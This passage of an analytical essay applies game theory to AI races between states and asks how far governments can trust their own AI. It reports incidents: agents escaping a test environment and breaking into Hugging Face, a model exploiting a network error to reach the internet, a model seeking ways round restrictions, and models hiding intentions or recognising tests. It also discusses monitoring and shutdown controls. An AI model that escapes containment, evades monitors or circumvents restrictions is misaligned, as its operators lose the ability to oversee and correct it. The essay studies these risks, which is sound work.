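# Racing on AI, trusting one's own systems, and limited agreements between rival states

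## The argument and the game theory it uses

In an AI race between states, each state advances its artificial intelligence faster than it otherwise would because it fears falling behind the other. The usual example is the United States and China. Supporters of racing expect the winner to gain economic and military power that the loser could not match. Critics expect the haste to make AI more dangerous for everyone, including the winner. Arms control scholars have studied similar contests for decades using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

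States racing on AI can still want things from each other. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would keep competing over AI while working together to reduce its risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Whether they can do both depends partly on how much each country trusts the other and its own AI systems.

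### The argument

The case for thinking that a race and an agreement can coexist has five steps:

1. Two powers each gain from leading in AI. (See "How trust in one's own AI changes the incentive to race".)
2. Each expects its own AI to serve it, and doubts the other's promises. (See "Why a state might trust its own AI more than its rival".)
3. So neither will slow down on the strength of a promise. (See "How trust in one's own AI changes the incentive to race".)
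4. Some harms from AI hurt both powers and help neither. (See "Why preventing domestic misuse can suit both sides".)
5. So an agreement to prevent those harms may hold while the race goes on. (See "How the race can undermine a narrow agreement" and the sections after it.)

Steps 3 and 5 are inferences, and either can fail even if everything before it is true. Step 1 is a weaker claim than most advocates of racing believe, because the five steps require only a lead that is worth having. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the advocates' view that whoever first controls artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field) will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this view and argue that racing is in nobody's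 interest.

Step 2 combines two beliefs that seem at odds, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls the paradox of trust. Own-AI trust is a state's belief that the AI it builds will do what the state wants. The lower the state's estimate of the probability of failure, the greater its trust. Trust is warranted when the evidence about the system supports it. Whether states can race while trusting their AI is therefore a separate question from whether AI built in a race warrants that trust.

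A belief can lead states to race even if it is false. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that decision makers respond to the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual situation. Confidence works the same way, so a government that is mistakenly confident in its AI will race as hard as one with good reason to be confident.

Whether a state's AI deserves its trust is harder to settle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing sacrifices some safety for speed, because rapid development leaves less room for caution. Advocates of racing reply that safety research needs advanced systems, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing down would slow the research too. If the critics are right, racing gives states less reason to trust their systems but may not reduce their trust. Two confident states could then race towards systems that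 fail them both.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A game has at least two players, each with at least two strategies, and every combination of choices leads to an outcome. A payoff is a number that shows how a player ranks an outcome. In the tables below, 4 marks the outcome a state likes best and 1 the outcome it likes least. The numbers show only this order. Under the definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a table with 100, 99, 2 and 1 in place of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would show the same game, and it makes no sense to compare one player's numbers with the other's.

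Governments sometimes reason like this in their own documents. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only one of the two rivals, Britain or Russia, built a line, it would gain an advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

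A best response is the strategy that gives a player its highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. A dominant strategy is a best response to everything the other player might do, so a player who has one does not need to predict the rival's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. According to W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, such an outcome is stable because neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Both players may still prefer a different outcome that neither can reach alone.

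### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. In an AI race, defection means advancing, or dropping a promised safeguard, while the other side keeps its word. Suppose states A and B have promised each other to hold back, and each must now decide whether to keep that promise without knowing the other's decision. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

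| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A advances** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by advancing. Advancing is better in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, and since the table is symmetrical it is B's as well. Both states therefore advance and get 2 each. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, and a state that held back on its own would drop from 2 to 1. Both would prefer to get 3 each by agreeing to hold back, but either could then get 4 by breaking the agreement.

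This result does not depend on mistrust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the reasoning requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Even if A were certain that B would keep its word, A would still advance, because that would give A its favourite outcome. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, step 3 of the argument holds whatever the two states think of each other's honesty.

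### The race as a stag hunt

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can run off after a hare. In this game cooperating is best if the other cooperates, and defecting is best if the other defects. Some writers call it a trust dilemma. Jervis applied it to weapons: a state in a stag hunt would like best for both sides to disarm, next best to be armed alone, then for both to be armed, and least of all to be disarmed alone. Put in terms of AI, the ranking gives this table:

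| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A advances** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change from the first table is that 3 and 4 are swapped, so each state now prefers joint restraint to a lead gained by cheating. A's best response is to do whatever B does: hold back if B holds back (4 against 3), advance if B advances (2 against 1). That makes two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both advance. Both states prefer the first, but they can remain in the second because a state that held back alone would drop from 2 to 1.

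The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Calculating A's expected payoffs requires treating the payoffs as amounts, not just as a ranking. A's expected payoff from holding back is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Its expected payoff from advancing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half.

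The worse it would be for A to be left behind, the more confidence A needs. If that outcome is worth −7 instead of 1, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but A should hold back only if *p* is above nine tenths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the stag hunt in which a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, and waiting alone for the stag is worth nothing. A hunter who thinks the partner is as likely to stay as to leave can expect 2 from the stag, and so should go after the hare. Game theorists call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium in such a case.

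Jervis considers this fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He gives the example of the American quarrel over the hydrogen bomb, where the two sides disagreed about how bad it would be to hold back alone. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union built the bomb first. Suspicion can also create more suspicion, since a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to leave first.

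In a stag hunt, step 3 therefore depends heavily on step 2, because a state that came to believe its rival's promise would have good reason to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, believing the promise would not give the state a reason to slow down.

Scholars disagree about which game fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, presents races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the prisoner's dilemma model to advocates of racing and reject it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that the contest can become a game of trust once states are sufficiently afraid of losing control of AI.

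Perhaps neither table fits. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) warns against assuming that every conflict is a missed chance for agreement. In what he calls deadlock, at least one state prefers a contest to mutual restraint, so there is nothing to agree on. The Straits Times reported that President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI. That could be deadlock, but it could equally be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state would welcome mutual restraint but still refuses to restrain itself. An observer can't tell which it is from the refusal alone.

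Oye's opposite case is harmony, in which each state does the helpful thing whatever the other does. Harmony matters for step 4 because if each power would thoroughly keep dangerous AI from its own criminals anyway, the two would have a common interest but no need for an agreement.

### Agreements without a court

Two companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma can sign a contract, and a court will make the one that breaks it pay. Great powers have no such court above them. Article 94 of the United Nations Charter commits members to obey the International Court of Justice in cases to which they are parties, but if the loser ignores a judgment, the winner can only turn to the Security Council, which "may" act if it sees fit. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025) point out in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* that the Council has never done so, and they think the veto held by its five permanent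 members, including the United States and China, is probably an important reason. The United States vetoed a draft resolution that called for compliance with the court's judgment against it in a case brought by Nicaragua (Security Council Report, *S/18428*). Garay and colleagues nonetheless judge that compliance with the court remains strong overall, so promises between states can be worth something even when no one can enforce them.

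Great powers need a self-enforcing agreement, one that each side keeps because doing so is in its own interest. Oye identifies repeated interaction as one source of such agreements. States that expect to go on dealing with each other must weigh the gain from cheating today against the cooperation they would lose later, which improves the prospects for cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. This effect weakens when a single move can change every later round, as a successful surprise attack can. A lead in AI big enough to settle the contest would weaken it in the same way.

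A limited agreement covers one narrow matter and does not interfere with the race to build more capable AI. "Limited" refers to the subject matter, so such an agreement can still be strict and last indefinitely. Even a six-month halt to training stronger models would not be limited in this sense, because it would interrupt the race.

The two powers could agree to prevent misuse by non-state groups, with each keeping its most capable models away from criminals and terrorists on its own territory. They could also agree to warn each other about a serious accident, such as an AI agent escaping its operators' control, before the other side mistakes it for an attack. Bessent named both subjects as matters for talks with China in September 2026, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The two powers could also promise each other that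 only humans, never AI systems, will decide to launch nuclear weapons.

Step 5 does not contradict step 3, because a state could keep all three promises and still build stronger AI at close to its former pace. The same two governments can be in a prisoner's dilemma over capabilities and in a stag hunt, or something near harmony, over what terrorists do with them. But this assumes that the two games stay separate, and sometimes they will not. For example, a warning about an accident may also reveal how advanced the sender's systems are, so a government with a lead to protect may prefer to keep quiet.

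## Why a state might trust its own AI more than its rival

### Harari's paradox

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk in Beijing on 24 March 2025, Harari said that he asks people who lead AI development why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them reply that they would prefer to be more careful, but that if they slowed down, their competitors would not, and the most ruthless people would end up dominating the world. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are building, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the same developers say that they could.

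Harari has put these questions to people from both American and Chinese companies. At Keio University in Tokyo eight days earlier, he named OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu as examples, according to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*. In Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, a conversation from October 2024, he said that developers distrust their competitors at home and abroad, and that those competitors say the same about them. The developers told him they thought they could "figure that out" when it came to trusting the AI.

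These are one man's reports of private conversations, and he gives no count of who said what. They also concern companies, while the argument is about states. A government has stronger grounds than a company for distrusting its rival, because no court will make the rival keep a promise. But it has weaker grounds for trusting its AI. It usually did not build the system and depends on what the developer reports, so trusting "its own" AI also means trusting the company that made it.

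The developers' two answers do not contradict each other, because one is about other people and the other is about AI. Harari objects to the evidence behind the answers. He argues that people have thousands of years of experience with other people, and understand both the craving for power and the forces that keep it in check. They have almost no experience with AI, and even primitive systems can lie, manipulate and adopt goals that their developers did not foresee.

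Experience can reduce trust as well as increase it, though. Decades of dealing with a rival may lead a government to distrust it, so humanity's long experience of human beings does not show that a rival deserves trust. Harari's point about AI still holds, because ignorance is no reason for confidence either. A developer with little evidence about a system should not put its chance of failure close to zero.

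### Ability and motives

A patient trusts a surgeon's ability if she expects the surgeon to operate well, and trusts the surgeon's motives if she expects an honest effort. Great powers mostly doubt each other's motives. Each accepts that the other could hold back from building stronger AI, but questions whether it wants to.

An AI system's ability and motives can both go wrong. It may misread an instruction, which is a failure of ability, or it may pursue a goal that its developers never meant to give it. Alignment aims to prevent the second problem, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes it as making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. A record of success at hard tasks supports trust in a system's ability but is weak evidence about its motives. If the motives are bad, more ability makes the system more dangerous.

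The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust between states as a belief about motives, namely that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and mistrust as the belief that it would rather exploit it. Wheeler (2008), in *Introductory paper*, quotes this definition from Kydd's 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. A state that trusts a rival in this sense believes that the rival has the payoffs of a stag hunt, not those of a prisoner's dilemma.

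A state may race even if it thinks its rival's motives are probably good. Suppose state A has stag hunt payoffs and thinks there is a 60% chance that state B does too. Even with those payoffs, B may advance out of fear that A will. If A thinks that a B with stag hunt payoffs would hold back 80% of the time, and that a B with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would never hold back, then the chance that B holds back is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. With the stag hunt payoffs in the earlier table, holding back is better for A only if that chance is above 50%, so A advances.

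A state can improve a rival's opinion of its motives through costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad motives would be unwilling to take. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) found that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the United States this way in the late 1980s. He took dramatic and often unilateral steps to disengage from Europe, which an expansionist leader would have avoided.

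Costly signals are harder to get from an AI system. A badly aligned system that could recognise a test would give up almost nothing by behaving well during it, so it might behave the same way as a well-aligned one. In this respect, a state could learn more about its rival's motives than about its own AI's.

Wheeler doubts that Kydd's definition captures trust at all. He draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who distinguished between predicting that others will do no harm and expecting them to do what is right. On Hollis's view, people who act fairly only as long as it benefits them are not trustworthy. But a sound prediction of the other side's behavior is enough for a self-enforcing agreement.

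Hollis's distinction may matter more for AI. According to a summary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, separates whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given from whether it has good values, and puts more weight on values. An AI with good values might refuse a government's order, which the developer could call a success but the government would call a failure.

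### What a builder can do that a rival cannot

Developers can fairly reply to Harari that they have far more power over their AI than any government has over its rival. A developer can run a system through thousands of invented situations to see how it behaves, which a government cannot do with a rival's leaders. The developer can also read the system's written reasoning, retrain it when it misbehaves and switch it off. OpenAI has built a control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

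Rival states also have opposed interests because they are competing for the same lead. Each gains if the other fails to get it, and neither can train the other to stop wanting it. An AI system starts with no territory or allies to defend, so its developers have at least a chance of giving it aims that suit them.

But a system with no reason to be hostile may still not be loyal. Harari compares the arrival of AI to the approach of alien spaceships. The visitors might be friendly, but most people would see the danger of relying on their goodwill. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, likewise writes of an intellect that people do not fully understand. He describes AI as "grown, more than designed" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*). If that is right, developers have no blueprint showing a system's aims and must infer them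 from its behaviour.

Tests can miss important behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable and the problem was visible only in the whole sequence. The company's existing tests missed these failures, which emerged only when employees began to use the model. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

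Reading a model's reasoning helps, but that reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes, citing research by scientists at Anthropic and others. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI has also proposed that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

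Harari adds that an AI can change radically after its developers have finished with it, because he counts a machine as AI only if it can learn and change by itself. His claim rests on this definition rather than on evidence, and a developer can freeze a model once training ends. Even a frozen model's behaviour can drift, though. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and improved them with further training. Replacing a model with a more capable one is a bigger change, since much of the evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

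### Three estimates

Three probabilities describe what state A believes about itself and its rival, B:

- *f* is the chance that A's own AI fails, meaning that it does something seriously contrary to what A wants.
- *r* is the chance that B's AI fails B in the same way.
- *p* is the chance that B keeps its word. This is the same *p* as in the stag hunt.

All three are A's estimates for some period, such as the life of an agreement. B has its own three estimates, which may be quite different.

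A state that trusts its own AI assigns a low *f*, the chance that the AI fails. The developers Harari met combine a low *f* with a low *p*, the chance that the rival keeps its word. For example, a state might think that its AI has a 5% chance of failing and that its rival has a 30% chance of keeping its word. These estimates are consistent because they concern different events. They don't show which danger is worse, since an AI failure could do far more harm than a broken promise. "How trust in one's own AI changes the incentive to race" works out their effect on the payoffs.

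Harari's paradox leaves out *r*, and including it reveals a real inconsistency. Suppose A puts *f* at 5% and *r* at 40%, and B makes the same estimates from its side. Each state then thinks its own AI is one-eighth as likely to fail as the other's. If both build AI by similar methods and in similar haste, the true chances should be close. If they are equal, the errors in A's two estimates must add up to at least 35 percentage points, and so must the errors in B's.

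Either state could still be right to trust its own AI. But if both systems are safe, or both are dangerous, each state should trust its own AI about as much as its rival's. One state could have a much safer system if it tested more or contained its models better, but it would need to point to that difference, because its confidence alone is not evidence when the other state is just as confident.

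American companies have already disagreed in this way. When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that month that Anthropic had also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluation. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was nervous about rumours that people were continuing to train because they thought "their model is a nice guy", according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Anthropic may be right about its guardrails, but outsiders can't know without seeing how they perform.

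### The evidence from 2026

OpenAI published a good deal in 2026 about how its systems misbehaved. In July, agents running on an unreleased model escaped the company's test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The agents had discovered one another and coordinated, according to Mint, and Altman said the incident surprised him.

That month OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored employees' access to its long-running model. The report covered only use by employees, so it could be accurate even though other agents had escaped from a test. A good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

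On 20 September a research model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company also held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

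OpenAI's leaders no longer sound like the developers in Harari's story. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. In Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki also thinks monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective. Altman says no lab has solved alignment, but he believes humans can stay in control even as AI approaches superintelligence. He is more confident in people's control over the AI than in the AI's motives.

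Some evidence supports confidence in control. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring, the system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September result is stronger evidence, because the replay tested the monitoring on an incident its designers had already studied. Neither result shows how many incidents the monitoring misses.

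A company that delays a model it could sell also shows that it is willing to give up revenue for safety. OpenAI reported in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. A company that cared only about speed would have been less willing to do either. This is a reason to trust the developer, but not necessarily its system, because a careful developer can still build one that fails.

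How far a state can trust its AI therefore depends on what the state lets it do. OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what models can access. When models are later put to use with wider access, the company relies more on alignment. A government that wants AI to defend its networks or help run its armed forces will have to give it wide access, so it would depend more on alignment, which OpenAI trusts less than access restrictions.

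A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. On this evidence, a state could reasonably trust a closely monitored system that it can shut down quickly. It would have much less reason to put *f* near zero for a system with wide access. Most of the evidence comes from one company that chose to publish its failures. A developer that publishes fewer failures may have a safer system, or may be searching for them less thoroughly.

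### How a race cuts the time for earning trust

Clean test results build trust slowly. If a system fails on a fraction *q* of tasks, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. So if a developer runs 3,000 realistic tests and sees no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. But a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000. To be equally confident that this chance is below 5%, the developer would need more than 58,000 clean tests.

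Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the system does not behave differently when it recognises a test, and that the system stays the same. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to collect much of this evidence again. Running many tests at once saves time, but long tasks may still take days or weeks each, and every test uses computing power that could have gone into building the next model.

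Fixing the failures takes more time. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI paused access. Before it let employees use the model again, it built new tests from the incidents, improved the model's training, added monitoring and replayed earlier cases. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. It also says securing its research systems has brought "great cost and delays". A competitor that skipped this work could use the time and computing power to get ahead.

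Developers feel that pressure even while they pause. When announcing the August measures, Pachocki spoke of the urgency of advancing and of preparing for similar developments outside OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The next month, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs, though agreement might be difficult (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

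OpenAI paused twice on its own, once for two weeks and once for 11 days, so competition does not rule out caution altogether. But a company can pause that briefly without giving up much of a lead. If a problem took a year to fix, a state that waited for the fix would lose that year while its rival carried on. Pachocki wants governments to make international coordination a priority, Mint reported, but they would have to coordinate with the rivals they distrust.

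Harari advises building more trust between humans before building superintelligent AI. A race also makes that harder, because each side can read the other's haste as a sign of bad motives and lower its estimate of *p*. Meanwhile, each side sees its own AI succeed at harder and harder tasks. Those successes are clear evidence of what the system can do, but evidence about its motives takes longer to gather. A government could easily mistake evidence of ability for evidence of good motives and lower its estimate of *f* with little new reason to do so.

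## How trust in one's own AI changes the incentive to race

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in a race even if neither wants to attack the other. Jervis gives the example of Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and take German colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, Britain objected that the fleet could only be for attack. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that the German navy was aimed at them, but that they often overlooked how exposed their own navy left Germany.

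This is the security dilemma, and it persists even when a government sincerely wants restraint. That government cannot bind its successors, so its rival has to prepare for future leaders who may think differently.

Jervis argues that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual restraint or lose less by holding back alone. It also helps if cheating brings little gain, if both sides would lose a lot in a mutual race, and if each expects the other to cooperate. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does before it acts. In the stag hunt, a hunter who will starve without food today may chase the hare even if he likes venison and trusts his companions.

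A state's trust in its own AI worsens two of these conditions. A state that expects its AI to work expects to gain more from racing alone and to lose less in a mutual race.

### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition can make developers less careful. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

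A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

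With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so extra risk hurts it less, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. Teams choose more safety when there is less enmity between them. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

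Knowledge of who is ahead can also make the race more dangerous. With μ at 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

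However, adding teams makes the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats a large field. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement. But later work supports the basic worry about adding teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

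The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous their AI is because they choose the level of danger. A real government could cut precautions and still believe its AI was safe. Changing only the estimated chance of failure isolates the effect of that belief.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. States A and B each choose whether to race or pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5, as though each had an even chance of winning safely later. A catastrophe harms each state by *C* = 4, four times the value of winning. The AI that wins the race fails with probability *f*, and its failure is a catastrophe for both. For now, A expects both states' systems to be equally reliable.

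If A races alone, it wins safely with probability 1 − *f* and suffers a catastrophe with probability *f*, so its expected payoff is (1 − *f*) − *fC*. If both race, each wins half the time, and A gets (1 − *f*)/2 − *fC*. If A pauses while B races, A cannot win but still faces the danger from B's AI, so it gets −*fC*.

| | *f* = 0.15 | *f* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A races alone | 0.25 | 0.90 |
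| Both race | −0.175 | 0.41 |
| A pauses alone | −0.6 | −0.08 |

At a 15% chance of failure, A does better to pause if B pauses (0.5 against 0.25) and to race if B races (−0.175 against −0.6), which makes the game a stag hunt. At 2%, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better to race whatever B does, although both states would prefer a shared pause to a shared race. The prize and the loss from catastrophe are the same in both columns, so A's trust in AI creates the temptation to defect.

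The incentive changes at *f* = 10%, where racing alone and a shared pause have the same expected payoff. More generally, the threshold is 0.5/(1 + *C*), where *C* is the loss from a catastrophe. If that loss were 49 instead of 4, A would be tempted to break the pause only if it put the chance of failure below 1%.

When *f* is above 10%, A's choice depends on *p*, its estimate of the chance that B keeps its word. By pausing, A gains 5*f* − 0.5 if B also pauses and loses (1 − *f*)/2 if B races. A should therefore pause when *p* is greater than (1 − *f*)/(9*f*). This threshold falls as A trusts AI less, from 63% at *f* = 15% to 26% at *f* = 30%.

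In this example, A never gains by pausing alone, however dangerous the AI is. B's AI is just as likely to fail whether or not A races, so by pausing alone A would only lose its own chance of winning. Fear of AI can make A keep a pause only if B pauses too.

A's payoffs also leave out the harm it does to B. At *f* = 2%, the two states' payoffs total 0.82 if A races alone, compared with 1 if both pause. A still gains from racing because it takes all of the benefit and bears only half of the expected harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates this effect from two other influences on racing, the contest between developers and how heavily they discount the future.

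Misplaced trust can be very harmful. Suppose both states believe that *f* is 2% when it is really 15%. They both race, expecting 0.41 each, but each gets −0.175 on average. If they had known the true figure, they would have been in a stag hunt, where they could have sustained a shared pause worth 0.5 each.

### Trusting one's own AI but not the rival's

A state may think its own AI is much safer than its rival's. Suppose A puts its own AI's chance of failure, *f*, at 2% and B's, *r*, at 30%. If both race, each wins half the time. A expects 0.90 when it wins and −1.2 when B wins, an average of −0.15. If A pauses and B races, A expects −1.2.

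A still gains 0.4 by breaking a shared pause, because that gain depends only on how safe A thinks its own AI is. But a shared pause is now worth 0.65 more to A than a shared race, compared with 0.09 when A put both systems' chance of failure at 2%. A also loses more by pausing alone instead of racing alongside B, 1.05 rather than 0.49. Distrust of B's AI therefore makes A want an agreement more and fear B's cheating more, but leaves A just as tempted to cheat.

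If B has the mirror image of these beliefs, both governments could sincerely ask for an agreement that both would then want to break. Each could even see its own cheating as a safety measure, since it would keep the more dangerous system from winning. The larger gain from a pause does help if each side expects the other to notice cheating and stop cooperating, because then each has more to lose. (See "Detecting and answering a broken agreement".)

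So far the example has assumed that racing doesn't make AI less reliable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by Joe Carlsmith to explain why it might. In that model, each developer can safely handle a certain range of AI capabilities, and has to hold back when its AI approaches the edge of that range. A race leaves less time to extend the range at each level of capability, and encourages developers to move people and AI systems from safety research to capabilities research.

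Suppose the chance of failure is 2% if one state races alone but 15% if both race. Racing alone still yields 0.90, but racing against a rival yields −0.175, which is worse than the −0.08 from letting the rival race alone. Each state's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. Game theorists call this chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A state that can convince its rival that it will never pause may get the rival to pause instead. It therefore has a reason to appear more confident in its AI than it is.

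A state could also miss the rise in *f*, especially if it uses AI to check AI. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that such checks create false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues use a richer model, in which two states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make their work as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, though its chances are lower if its rival races. The model has four main variables:

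- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading state's advantage in things like computing power and research.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so this is the same scale as in the worked example.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins. When σ is low, even a small lead is nearly decisive.

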